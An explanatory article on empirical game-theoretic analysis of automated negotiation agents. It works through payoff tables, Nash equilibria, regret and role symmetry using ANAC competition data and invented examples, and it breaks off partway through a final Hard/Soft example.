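# Empirical game-theoretic analysis of automated negotiation strategies

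## Negotiating programs and the problem of comparing them

Automated negotiation is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with programs that bargain on behalf of people or organisations. Such a program, called a negotiation agent, makes, accepts and rejects offers, for instance for a buyer settling a price and a delivery date with a supplier. Researchers usually compare agents by entering them in a tournament and ranking them by their average result. Empirical game-theoretic analysis starts from the same kind of simulated matches, but the analyst treats the choice of an agent as a move in a game, estimates what each agent earns against every other agent, and looks for combinations of choices that nobody has a reason to change. Its results for negotiation agents can differ from a tournament ranking. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2025) surveys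 more than twenty years of the method's use in auctions, markets, recreational games and cyber-security.

### A negotiation with six deals

Suppose a café wants to buy an espresso machine from a dealer. They have two issues to settle, the price (€800, €900 or €1,000) and the delivery date (this week or next month), so there are six possible deals. Each side has a utility function, which assigns each deal a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest and most common case, the function is a weighted sum. Each option on an issue has a value between 0 and 1, each issue has a weight, and the utility of a deal is the sum of each chosen option's value multiplied by its issue's weight.

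The café opens on Monday, so it puts a weight of 0.6 on delivery and 0.4 on price. The dealer puts 0.8 on price and 0.2 on delivery, and would rather deliver next month. Both give the middle price a value of 0.5.

| Deal | Café's utility | Dealer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| €800, this week | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| €900, this week | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| €1,000, this week | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| €800, next month | 0.4 | 0.2 |
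| €900, next month | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| €1,000, next month | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Each side also has a reservation value, the utility it receives if there is no deal. In this example it is 0.3 for both, since the café could buy a used machine and the dealer could wait for another customer. Only two deals then leave both sides better off than no deal: delivery this week at €900 or €1,000. The café prefers €900 and the dealer prefers €1,000.

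Negotiating is difficult because each agent knows only its own column of the table and its own reservation value, and has to guess the rest from the offers it receives. A scenario is the set of deals together with the two utility functions. An agent's role is the side it takes in the scenario, here buyer or seller. A session is one run from the first offer to a deal or the deadline.

In the usual procedure, the alternating offers protocol, one agent opens with an offer and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. The café's agent might open with €800 this week, and the dealer's agent might counter with €1,000 next month. The café's agent then offers €900 this week. That offer is worth 0.4 to the dealer, compared with 0.3 for no deal. The dealer's agent can accept it or hold out for €1,000 and risk reaching the deadline without a deal.

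Agents differ mainly in how they handle that kind of decision. A hardliner repeats demands close to its maximum until time runs out. Time-dependent agents lower their demands on a schedule, some at a steady rate and some only near the deadline. Imitators answer a concession with one of similar size. More elaborate agents model the opponent. For example, if the dealer's agent concedes on the delivery date but hardly at all on the price, price probably matters more to the dealer, so it becomes worth proposing fast delivery at a high price. Many agents mix these approaches.

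### The competition and its score

Much of the field's evidence on which approach works comes from the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which has run every year since 2010. The 2026 edition ended in Bremen in August, and ANAC (2026) has announced an eighteenth edition for Kyoto in 2027. Its main league, in which agents bargain with other agents, is now called the Automated Negotiation League (ANL).

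*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes how the second edition, ANAC 2011, worked. Eighteen teams from seven institutes each submitted an agent and a scenario. Every pair of agents met twice in every scenario, swapping roles the second time. This took 5,508 sessions, and the organisers ran the qualifying round three times, for 16,524 sessions in all. With a limit of three minutes per session, that meant up to 826 hours of bargaining, which they spread over five computers. Eight agents went through to a final with eight scenarios, which ranged from three possible deals to 390,625.

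In four of those eight final scenarios, a deal was also worth less the later it was made. Its utility was multiplied by a discount factor raised to the power *t*, where *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. In a scenario about buying a laptop, the factor was 0.424, so a deal kept about 65 per cent of its value at the halfway point and 42 per cent at the deadline.

In 2011, an agent's tournament score was its average utility over all its sessions, across all the opponents it met. This average has remained the usual measure, with adjustments from year to year. The latest rules, in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), set the deadline at a known number of rounds and score an agent only on its gain over its reservation value, as a share of the largest possible gain. Under these rules, if the café's agent closed at €900 this week, it would score (0.8 − 0.3) / (1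 − 0.3), or about 0.71, and the dealer's agent would score about 0.14.

The 2026 rules add one more point per session, which the two agents divide according to how well each estimated the other's preferences. The organisers compare each agent's estimated ranking of the deals with the true one, and the more accurate agent takes the larger share. An agent that produces no estimate gets none of that point. The 2026 score therefore rewards misleading the opponent as well as bargaining, so a high place in 2026 is not quite the same achievement as a high place in 2011. The leaderboard in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) still reduces 25,600 sessions in eight scenarios to one score per agent.

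### How one weak opponent can decide the ranking

An agent's average score depends on which opponents it faces. The example below uses invented figures for three agents: a hardliner, a conceder that gives way quickly, and a modeller that estimates the opponent's preferences and looks for deals good for both. Each figure is the row agent's average utility against the column agent, over both roles, with a reservation value of zero. The tournament score leaves out self-play (sessions between copies of the same agent), as the 2011 schedule did.

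| | Hardliner | Conceder | Modeller | Tournament score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 |
| Conceder | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Modeller | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The hardliner wins comfortably because it scores 0.95 against the conceder. It scores only 0.40 against the modeller, because many of those sessions end without a deal. If a second modeller replaces the conceder, the hardliner's score drops to 0.40 and the two modellers score 0.50 each, so the hardliner finishes last even though its code has not changed.

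Baarslag and colleagues found the same weakness among real entrants. Some agents did well in the tournament only where they could exploit weaker opponents, and did not necessarily do well against the top agents or in self-play. Their tests against fixed benchmark agents suggest why. The best entrants tried to exploit an opponent that conceded steadily. Against an opponent that never conceded, some took any agreement they could get, while others refused to give way and risked ending with zero. A hardliner's score therefore depends heavily on which of these types are in the pool.

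The tournament score still measures performance in that particular pool. But someone choosing an agent for future use will want to know what the other side is likely to choose, and the other side has the same concern, which makes the choice a game theory problem.

### Choosing an agent as a game

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Here the players are people or firms, and their strategies are the agents they can choose. With two players and the three agents above, there are nine combinations, or profiles. At the profile (hardliner, conceder), for example, the payoffs are 0.95 and 0.20. The game is symmetric because both players can read their payoffs from the same table. Symmetry is convenient, but real negotiations often lack it.

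A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given the other players' choices. The best response to a conceder is the hardliner, which earns 0.95, and the best response to a hardliner is the modeller, which earns only 0.30.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium is pure if each player picks a single agent. In this game, both players choosing the modeller is a pure equilibrium, because each earns 0.70 and would earn only 0.40 by switching alone to the hardliner or 0.50 by switching alone to the conceder. It is the game's only equilibrium, and neither player uses the tournament winner in it.

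An equilibrium is mixed if players randomise. Without the modeller, there would be a mixed equilibrium in which each player chose the hardliner with probability 7/11 and the conceder with probability 4/11. Both agents would earn about 0.35 on average against an opponent who randomised this way, so neither player could gain by changing the odds.

Regret measures how far a profile is from being an equilibrium. Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the payoff from choosing agent *a* when the other player chooses *b*. The regret of a player who chooses *a* against *b* is the largest *u*(*a′*, *b*) over all available agents *a′*, minus *u*(*a*, *b*). The regret of the profile is the larger of the two players' regrets, and it is zero at an equilibrium. When both choose the hardliner, each earns 0 and could earn 0.30 by switching to the modeller, so the regret is 0.30.

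### Why not solve the negotiation itself?

A more ambitious analysis would treat each offer as a move and work out how a rational side should bargain, without reference to any existing program. This quickly becomes unmanageable, even with the café's six possible deals. A complete strategy must specify a reply to every possible history of offers. Before the sixth turn there are 6⁵ = 7,776 histories, and for each the agent can accept, walk away or make one of six counteroffers, so the number of possible rules for that turn alone has more than seven thousand digits. In the largest ANAC 2011 scenario, there are about 150 billion possible histories after just two offers.

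Hidden preferences and a real-time deadline add to the difficulty caused by size. To calculate what an offer is worth, a side needs probabilities for its opponent's possible preferences, but the 2011 rules didn't give the agents these probabilities, or even the order in which the opponent ranked the options on an issue. Because the deadline was in real time, the number of offers depended on how long each program took to compute the next one.

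Theorists can solve bargaining models by leaving out these complications. Wellman and colleagues point out that conclusions from simplified models depend on the simplifications, and that someone has to judge whether the omissions matter. Empirical game-theoretic analysis keeps the complications in a simulator but limits players to a short list of agents, so the resulting empirical game is small enough to solve. Its payoffs are estimates, however, and its equilibria hold only among the agents on the list.

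### Where the method came from

Wellman and colleagues trace the idea of a game with a deliberately restricted strategy set to the 2000 version of an economics paper by Olivier Armantier, Jean-Pierre Florens and Jean-François Richard. An earlier version (1998), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Models*, already proposed a "constrained strategic equilibrium", computed by Monte Carlo simulation (averaging over many random draws). Their later paper, *Approximation of Nash Equilibria in Bayesian Games* (2008), showed that a sequence of such constrained equilibria approximates an equilibrium of the original game under standard conditions. This offers some reassurance to analysts who can keep enlarging the set of strategies, but the result does not cover a single fixed list of competition entries.

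The earliest game model estimated from simulated strategies that Wellman and colleagues could find is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation. Walsh simulated firms bidding in an auction that determined whether a supply chain formed and who belonged to it, estimated the payoffs of different combinations of bidding strategies, and identified approximate equilibria among them. He then joined a group at IBM that studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. Their joint 2002 paper was, according to Wellman and colleagues, the first to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of games estimated by simulation. It also introduced the "heuristic payoff table", the forerunner of the payoff tables in negotiation research. Wellman (2006) named the method in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*.

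Much of the early practice came from the Trading Agent Competition, in which research groups independently wrote programs to trade in simulated markets. Its supply chain game posed the same problem that ANAC would pose later. In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman accepted tournament success as evidence of an agent's quality but observed that a tournament follows only one path through the possible combinations of agents. They ran extensive further simulations with agents from the 2005 and 2006 tournaments and found that the 2005 agents interacted in ways the tournament had not revealed. They also derived a candidate equilibrium from the best strategies known by 2006 and used it as a fixed population of opponents for comparing that year's entrants. Baarslag and colleagues applied the same approach to negotiation, with the ANAC 2011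 finalists as the available strategies.

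## How a payoff table is built from simulated matches and solved

An empirical game starts with a list of agents that players may choose and a list of scenarios in which those agents will meet. Each agent negotiates with every listed agent, including a copy of itself, in every scenario and in both roles. Many agents randomise some of their offers, and a real-time deadline adds further variation, so the analyst repeats each pairing and averages the results.

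The ANAC 2011 schedule had no self-play, so Baarslag and colleagues had to run self-play sessions afterwards to complete their table. These were necessary because whether it is stable for everyone to choose the same agent depends on how that agent scores against itself. One session between two copies gives a result for each role, so *n* agents need *n*² sessions per scenario. For the eight finalists and eight scenarios of 2011, that makes 512 sessions. With the 30 repetitions they used, the total is 15,360 sessions, or up to 768 hours of bargaining at three minutes a session.

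### From sessions to a payoff

The calculation here follows de Jonge (2025), in *Introduction to Automated Negotiation*, a textbook for computer science students who are new to the subject. The payoff of agent *i* against agent *j* is

*U*(*i*, *j*) = (1/*m*) × Σₛ ½ × [*F*ₛ(*i*, *j*) + *G*ₛ(*i*, *j*)]

Here *m* is the number of scenarios, and the sum runs over all of them. *F*ₛ(*i*, *j*) is agent *i*'s average utility over the repeated sessions in scenario *s* when it takes the first role, for instance the buyer's, and agent *j* takes the second. *G*ₛ(*i*, *j*) is agent *i*'s average utility when they swap roles. Agent *j*'s utility from the same sessions goes into a different cell, *U*(*j*, *i*).

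In the café and dealer example, suppose agent *i* plays three sessions against agent *j* in each role, and every deal is for delivery this week. As the café's agent, *i* buys once at €900 (utility 0.8), buys once at €1,000 (0.6) and once fails to reach a deal (0.3), for an average of 0.567. As the dealer's agent, it sells once at €900 (0.4) and twice at €1,000 (0.8 each), for an average of 0.667. The average over the two roles is 0.617. If a second scenario gives 0.580, averaging the two scenarios gives *i* a payoff of 0.598 against *j*.

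The failed session counts, at the reservation value. An average over agreements alone would flatter an agent that closes few deals but good ones.

When every role of every scenario has the same number of sessions, the formula gives the plain mean of all sessions. The order of averaging matters when the numbers are uneven, for example because some sessions crashed or the analyst ran extra ones. With three sessions as the café and nine as the dealer, and the same averages as before, pooling all twelve would give 0.642 instead of 0.617 because the dealer's side came up more often. Averaging within each role first prevents this. Giving the two roles equal weight also makes the game symmetric, provided each player expects to take either role equally often.

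### Solving a table of four agents

De Jonge illustrates the next step with four made-up agents. Each figure in the table is the row agent's payoff against the column agent, and the highest figure in each column is in bold. An agent's tournament score is the mean of its row, this time including self-play.

| | MegaBarter3000 | IlPadrino | CrazyAgent | RandomAgent | Tournament score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
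| MegaBarter3000 | 0.53 | 0.23 | **0.80** | **0.90** | 0.615 |
| IlPadrino | **0.91** | **0.82** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.508 |
| CrazyAgent | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.320 |
| RandomAgent | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.275 |

MegaBarter3000 wins the tournament by a wide margin, but finding equilibria requires comparing the payoffs within each column. A column holds the opponent's choice fixed, so its highest payoff identifies the best response to that choice. IlPadrino is the best response to MegaBarter3000, with 0.91, and to itself, with 0.82. MegaBarter3000 is the best response only to CrazyAgent and RandomAgent.

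If a bold figure lies on the diagonal, the agent is a best response to itself, so there is a pure equilibrium in which both players choose it. IlPadrino is the only such agent here. Two players who both used the tournament winner would earn 0.53 each, and either could raise its own payoff to 0.91 by switching to IlPadrino.

Equilibria can also lie off the diagonal, when two different agents are best responses to each other. Checking a pair means looking in both agents' columns. IlPadrino is the best response to MegaBarter3000, but MegaBarter3000 is not the best response to IlPadrino, because it earns 0.23 against IlPadrino and the best response earns 0.82. No pair of different agents meets the condition, so the table's only pure equilibrium is on the diagonal.

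The game has no mixed equilibria either, because dominance eliminates every strategy except IlPadrino. A player who chooses MegaBarter3000 90% of the time and IlPadrino otherwise earns 0.568, 0.289, 0.740 and 0.820 in the four columns, more in each than CrazyAgent or RandomAgent would earn. A player who cares about its payoff therefore has no reason to pick either. With those two removed, IlPadrino earns more than MegaBarter3000 in both remaining columns, so MegaBarter3000 is eliminated too.

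MegaBarter3000 placed first because of two opponents that no sensible player would choose. In a tournament of MegaBarter3000 and IlPadrino alone, it would score 0.38 and IlPadrino 0.865. MegaBarter3000 can still be the better choice for a player who expects weak opponents. If a player expects to meet RandomAgent with probability *q* and IlPadrino otherwise, the expected score is 0.90*q* + 0.23(1 − *q*) with MegaBarter3000 and 0.10*q* + 0.82(1 − *q*) with IlPadrino, so MegaBarter3000 is better when *q* exceeds about 0.42. The equilibrium applies to players who expect the other side to choose as carefully as they do.

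### Regret, cell by cell

Subtracting each figure from the highest in its column gives the regret of a player who chose the row agent against the column agent.

| | MegaBarter3000 | IlPadrino | CrazyAgent | RandomAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaBarter3000 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IlPadrino | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| CrazyAgent | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| RandomAgent | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

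When one player uses IlPadrino and the other uses MegaBarter3000, the first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 0.59. The profile's regret is the larger of the two. Apart from the equilibrium, the profile where both players choose MegaBarter3000 has the lowest regret, at 0.38. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is still a large incentive to switch.

An ε-Nash equilibrium is a profile with a regret of at most ε. This looser notion is useful for an empirical game because its payoffs are estimates, so a regret of 0.002 may just be noise.

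### Finding mixed equilibria

Some tables have no pure equilibrium. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, but it may require players to randomise. Other tables have both pure and mixed equilibria. If the only choices are the hardliner and the conceder from the earlier three-agent example, each is the best response to the other. The table then has a mixed equilibrium and two pure ones, both off the diagonal, in which one player uses the hardliner and the other uses the conceder.

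In the mixed equilibrium, a player randomises only between choices that earn the same on average. If the opponent picks the hardliner with probability *p*, then choosing the hardliner earns 0.95(1 − *p*) and choosing the conceder earns 0.20*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*). Setting the two equal gives *p* = 7/11.

The same idea works for longer lists. The analyst guesses each player's support, which is the set of agents that player uses with positive probability. The analyst then solves for the probabilities that make the agents in each support earn equally well, and checks that no agent outside the support would earn more. Programs such as Gambit, which is free, automate this and several faster methods.

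The number of possible guesses grows quickly with the number of agents. Four agents can form 15 different supports, which makes 225 combinations for two players. Eight agents make 65,025, and twenty make more than a trillion. Better algorithms skip most of these combinations, and tables with eight or ten agents rarely cause difficulty in practice. But Wellman and colleagues note that computing a Nash equilibrium is believed to be intractable in general, meaning that for some games the computation becomes impractical as the table gets larger. Adding a third player usually makes the problem harder, because the equations then contain products of different players' probabilities and are no longer linear.

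Analysts of empirical games therefore often use replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which successful types spread through a population. Each agent starts with some share of the population. At every step the program computes what each agent earns on average against the current mixture, and updates the shares:

new share = old share × [1 + *α* × (agent's payoff − population's average payoff)]

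The constant *α* sets the size of the steps. In de Jonge's table, with equal shares at the start and *α* = 1, MegaBarter3000 initially grows fastest, from 25 to 29.6 per cent, because each agent's payoff is its tournament score when shares are equal. But its lead came from playing CrazyAgent and RandomAgent, whose shares shrink. After two updates IlPadrino earns more than MegaBarter3000 (0.605 against 0.557), and after four it has the largest share, which then approaches 100 per cent.

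This method has three limitations. The shares can cycle without settling, as may happen when agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. An agent whose share starts at zero stays at zero, so a population made up entirely of MegaBarter3000 would never change, even though it is not an equilibrium. And a single population can only reach equilibria in which all players use the same mixture, so it would miss the two pure equilibria between the hardliner and the conceder. Wellman and colleagues describe the usual precautions, which are to start from many mixtures, compute the regret of each result, and have another algorithm available.

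Baarslag and colleagues did not look for mixed equilibria because, they argued, people are averse to risk and would rather have a representative that behaves predictably. This is a reasonable view of what users want, but it means a search can fail to find an equilibrium even though one exists.

### More than two players

A negotiation competition has more than two entrants. To test whether any of them would gain by submitting a different agent, the analysis treats every entrant as a player. The number of profiles grows quickly with the number of players. If each of eight players can choose any of eight agents, there are 8⁸ profiles, almost 16.8 million.

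Symmetry reduces the number a good deal. If it makes no difference which player has which agent, a profile is just a list of counts, such as six players with IlPadrino and two with MegaBarter3000. For *n* players and *k* agents, the number of distinct lists is

(*n* + *k* − 1)! / (*n*! × (*k* − 1)!)

which for eight players and eight agents gives 6,435. For two players and eight agents it cuts 64 profiles to 36.

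The heuristic payoff table, which the IBM group introduced in 2002, stores a game in this form. Each row has the counts on the left and, on the right, what a player using each agent earns in that profile. A tournament with three players who choose between MegaBarter3000 and IlPadrino needs four rows instead of eight:

| Players with MegaBarter3000 | Players with IlPadrino | MegaBarter3000 earns | IlPadrino earns |
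|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.530 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0.380 | 0.910 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.230 | 0.865 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 0.820 |

All these figures come from the two-player table. In the second row, each player with MegaBarter3000 meets one copy of its own agent, for 0.53, and one IlPadrino, for 0.23, and the average is 0.38. The calculation works because a tournament score is only an average of two-party results, so nobody has to stage the three-player tournaments. In general, if *c*ⱼ players have chosen agent *j*, a player with agent *i* scores

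[Σⱼ *c*ⱼ × *U*(*i*, *j*) − *U*(*i*, *i*)] / (*n* − 1)

The formula includes the subtraction because a player does not negotiate with itself. When six players use IlPadrino and two use MegaBarter3000, the formula gives about 0.85 for IlPadrino and 0.27 for MegaBarter3000.

Baarslag and colleagues needed only 64 pairwise values to compute the scores in all 6,435 profiles. Pairwise values are not enough for the Trading Agent Competition's supply chain game, in which six agents trade in one market and each agent's earnings depend on what all the others do at the same time. Its analysts therefore had to simulate the six-player combinations directly. The same would apply to a negotiation among three or more parties.

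With more players, new equilibria can appear. If eight players choose between the hardliner and the conceder from the earlier example, there is a pure equilibrium in which five choose the hardliner and three choose the conceder. The hardliners score 0.41 and the conceders 0.31. A hardliner who switched would fall to 0.37, and a conceder who switched would fall to 0.27, because six hardliners would then have only two conceders to exploit. The share of hardliners, five in eight, is close to 7/11, the probability of choosing the hardliner in the two-player mixed equilibrium.

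The example also shows that the analysis assumes entrants care about utility rather than rank. A conceder who switches loses utility but rises from joint last to joint first, because the two remaining conceders drop to 0.26. An entrant who cares only about rank would switch. Baarslag and colleagues acknowledge that scoring well in a tournament is a somewhat different aim from doing well in each negotiation. They treat maximising one's own utility as a good approximation, because an agent cannot control the sessions between its rivals. For someone choosing an agent to buy espresso machines, utility is the right measure anyway.

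### Solving a game without filling in the table

Where the pairwise shortcut fails, simulating a complete table often takes too much computation, but checking a proposed equilibrium takes far less than finding one. To check a pure profile, the analyst needs only its payoffs and those of the profiles that differ from it by one player's choice. If eight players all choose the same one of eight agents, symmetry leaves seven other profiles to simulate.

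Wellman, Sodomka and Greenwald (2012), in *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions*, simulated only some of the possible strategy profiles when they compared programs that bid in several auctions at once. After defining the environment and listing the bidding strategies, they simulated each selected profile at least a million times, analysed the resulting game, and used the results to decide which strategies and profiles to try next. Their largest setting, with eight bidders and 29 strategies, had about 30 million profiles, of which they simulated 9,096, or 0.03 per cent. In a smaller setting with three bidders, they covered about 10 per cent. Even with this partial coverage, the project took tens of years of processor time. In each of the five settings, they confirmed exactly one equilibrium in which all bidders used the same mixture of strategies.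 They thought further equilibria of that kind were unlikely but could not rule them out.

The choice of what to simulate next can be automated. Minimum-regret-first search records, for every profile simulated so far, the largest gain it has found from one player switching strategy. It then picks the profile with the smallest recorded gain and simulates one of its untried deviations. If that deviation yields a larger gain, the recorded value rises and the search may move to another profile. Once the search has simulated all of a profile's deviations, the recorded value is the profile's true regret. Wellman and colleagues report that the method typically confirms a low-regret profile after exploring a small part of the profile space.

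Reducing the number of players also reduces the number of simulations needed. One technique, deviation-preserving reduction, uses a smaller game in which each player controls one agent and treats every other player as a block of agents that all make the same choice. Erik Brinkman's 2018 dissertation used four or six such players to study financial markets with up to 216 traders. The approximation can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, but Brinkman found that the extra regret was small compared with the random variation in the models.

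A third option is to estimate missing payoffs from neighbouring ones. In an auction example from Wellman and colleagues, bidders offer a fixed fraction of what an item is worth to them, so payoffs for the fraction 0.4 can be estimated by interpolating between those for 0.3 and 0.5. In one profile, interpolation gave a payoff of 47.9, while simulation gave 50.5. Interpolation needs strategies that differ along a scale. It could suit negotiation agents that follow the same concession schedule at different speeds, but not competition entries written by different teams, because those don't differ along a single scale.

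### Where the model departs from the negotiation

A solved table omits or simplifies several parts of the negotiation it models, most obviously the range of strategies. Both players choosing IlPadrino has zero regret in de Jonge's table, but if someone wrote a fifth agent that earned 0.90 against IlPadrino, the regret would rise to 0.08 and the profile would no longer be an equilibrium. Adding strategies can raise the regret of an existing profile but never lower it. Testing a new agent takes few extra sessions in a two-party setting. A ninth agent adds one row and one column to a table of eight, which requires 17 more sessions per scenario and repetition.

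The payoffs also depend on the scenarios. In the ANAC 2011 final, ValueModelAgent scored 0.617 overall, but it averaged 0.951 in a scenario about a car and 0.037 in one about energy supply, where the two sides' interests conflicted much more. Baarslag and colleagues observed that most of the competition's scenarios were fairly small and cooperative, which favoured agents that concede little. A firm whose negotiations resemble the energy scenario would want a table built from similar scenarios, and that table might have different equilibria.

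The payoffs also depend on assumptions built into the simulator. The same two programs can produce different payoffs on different machines, since a faster computer lets an agent make more offers before a real-time deadline and perhaps learn more about its opponent. Using a fixed number of rounds instead, as in the 2026 league, removes most of this effect, but it also removes the time pressure, which may be part of the real negotiation.

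The table reduces a long exchange of offers to a single choice of agent, which each player makes beforehand. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) distinguishes the two levels by calling a move in the underlying game an "action" and a choice in the empirical game a "strategy" or "style of play". The agents still react to each other's offers during a session, and the payoffs reflect this. But in the model, a player cannot watch the first few minutes and then switch agents.

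This affects how to interpret a tough agent's success. Suppose the dealer's agent refuses €900 with delivery this week even on the last turn. Refusing then is a mistake, because the offer is worth 0.4 and no deal is worth 0.3. Subgame perfection, a stricter concept in game theory, excludes such threats by requiring sensible play from every point onwards, but as Wellman and colleagues point out, applying it requires a model that contains the sequence of moves. A payoff table assumes the agent will carry out its threat, so the agent may earn a high payoff because its opponents give in before the deadline. That is correct if the program runs without its owner, since nobody will be there to relent. If the dealer can step in and accept at the last moment, and the café knows it, the table overstates the threat's value.

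## Why a negotiation is usually not a symmetric game

A payoff table with one number for each pair of agents also leaves out which side of the deal each player is on, so the two players become interchangeable. But an agent that suits the café buying espresso machines may not suit the dealer selling them. Whether the omission matters depends on who will use the agents and for what.

### When a two-player game is symmetric

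In general, a two-player game needs two payoff tables. Let *A*(*a*, *b*) be what player 1 earns when it chooses *a* and player 2 chooses *b*, and let *B*(*a*, *b*) be what player 2 earns at the same profile. The game is symmetric if both players have the same list of choices and, for every pair of choices,

*B*(*a*, *b*) = *A*(*b*, *a*)

In a symmetric game, if the two players exchange choices, they also exchange payoffs. One player's payoff table is therefore the other's with rows and columns swapped, so the analyst needs only one.

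A game can offer both players the same choices without being symmetric. Wellman and colleagues give the standard example of two people who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Going to Bach together is worth 3 to the Bach lover and 2 to the other, the values are reversed for Stravinsky, and going separately is worth nothing to either. If both choose Bach, they get different payoffs, which cannot happen in a symmetric game when both players make the same choice.

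The same game becomes symmetric if the choices are "my favourite" and "the other's favourite". If one player insists and the other gives way, the one who insists earns 3 and the other earns 2, whichever player insists. A negotiating agent also usually follows rules defined relative to its own preferences. It receives its utility function as an input and, for example, starts with its own best deal and concedes from there. Two sides can therefore want opposite things and still be in a symmetric game, as long as each side's position mirrors the other's.

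### What breaks the symmetry

Few realistic scenarios pass that test. The utility functions pass if the list of both parties' utilities for every possible deal stays the same when the two numbers in each pair are swapped. A negotiation over a single price often passes. The café's negotiation fails because delivery this week at €900 is worth 0.8 to the café and 0.4 to the dealer, and no deal has those two values reversed.

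With delivery this week, conceding €100 between €900 and €1,000 lowers the café's utility by 0.2 and the dealer's by 0.4. The café loses less by conceding, so an agent that wins by holding out until its opponent concedes will probably earn more when it sells than when it buys.

Different reservation values can have the same effect even if the utility functions mirror each other. Suppose another customer appears and the dealer's reservation value rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The dealer now prefers no deal to selling at €900 this week. The only deal both sides would still accept is €1,000 this week, so even a patient, skilful agent working for the café can no longer get the lower price.

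Time discounting is a less obvious source of asymmetry, because the same discount factor can affect the two sides differently. Suppose a deal at the deadline keeps 70 per cent of its value for both sides. The café would rather pay €1,000 now, for a utility of 0.6, than wait and pay €900 at the deadline, for 0.56. The dealer does better by waiting, because selling for €1,000 at the deadline gives it 0.56, while accepting €900 now gives it 0.4.

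The order of moves matters too. When the number of rounds is known, whoever opens determines who makes the last offer. If the dealer makes it, the dealer can offer the machine for €1,000 this week, and a café that cares only about its utility will accept because 0.6 is better than 0.3. If the café makes it, the café can get the machine for €900 by the same reasoning. One side may also have more information. A dealer that has sold hundreds of machines knows roughly what cafés will pay, whereas the café may be buying its first.

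The two sides may also have different agents to choose from. A procurement department might choose among programs that can only buy. Competitions avoid this problem by requiring every entry to negotiate in either role.

### How averaging over roles restores symmetry

The usual payoff formula gives equal weight to an agent's results in both roles. This makes the game symmetric under equal role frequency, the assumption that an agent will take each role of each scenario equally often. The derivation is short. As before, *F*(*a*, *b*) and *G*(*a*, *b*) are agent *a*'s average utilities against *b* in the first and the second role. Player 1 chooses *a*, player 2 chooses *b*, and player 1 takes the first role with probability *p*. Their expected payoffs are

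player 1: *p* × *F*(*a*, *b*) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(*a*, *b*)

player 2: *p* × *G*(*b*, *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *F*(*b*, *a*)

*G* comes first in player 2's payoff because player 2 has the second role whenever player 1 has the first. If *p* is one half, player 2 earns ½ × [*F*(*b*, *a*) + *G*(*b*, *a*)]. Player 1 would earn the same amount by choosing *b* against *a*, so the game is symmetric even if the scenario strongly favors one role.

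For any other value of *p*, player 1's payoff from choosing *b* against *a* differs from player 2's by (2*p* − 1) × [*F*(*b*, *a*) − *G*(*b*, *a*)]. If player 1 sells 90 per cent of the time and agent *b* earns 0.3 more as a seller than as a buyer, player 1 earns 0.24 more than player 2 from the same choice.

If there are several scenarios, the argument applies to each one, and an average of symmetric games is symmetric. The scenarios can have different weights, as long as the two roles within each scenario are equally frequent. The argument also covers the order of moves if the same role always makes the opening offer, or if the players take turns making it.

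Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same construction for any number of players. They use negotiation games to compare algorithms that train agents by trial and error. In an asymmetric game, each algorithm produces a separate policy for each position, just as a Go algorithm produces one for black and one for white. Each simulated match randomly assigns the *n* players to the *n* positions, with all *n*! assignments equally likely. Li and Wellman note that this amounts to adding a chance move at the start of the game. They also say it assumes that developing good strategies is equally important for every position. If it is not, they recommend a model that keeps the positions apart.

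### What symmetry is good for

Symmetry halves the table, from 128 numbers to 64 for eight agents, but it does not reduce the number of sessions, since every pair still has to meet in both roles. The savings are larger with many players. According to *Decentralized Role Assignment in Multi-Agent Teams via Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021), symmetry lets its method handle games with up to 100 agents. But the paper, which concerns teams of robots, adds that symmetry is rare in robotics because two robots in one environment are hardly ever in exactly the same state.

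Symmetry also guarantees an equilibrium in which all players use the same agent or the same mixture of agents. With two players and two agents, if either agent is a best response to itself, both players can choose it. Otherwise, the best response to each agent is the other one. As the opponent's probability of using the first agent rises from 0 to 1, the first agent's advantage over the second goes from positive to negative, so at some probability it is zero. If both players use the first agent with that probability, neither can gain by changing. Nash proved the general result for any finite symmetric game.

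Searching for symmetric equilibria also takes less work. All players have the same support, so an analyst with eight agents checks 255 possible supports instead of 65,025 pairs of supports. And the result is convenient because every player uses the same agent or the same mixture.

### What the average hides

In this hypothetical example, a seller and a buyer can each play Hard or Soft. Each cell lists the seller's payoff first.

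| | Buyer plays Hard | Buyer plays Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Seller plays Hard | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Seller plays Soft | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 |

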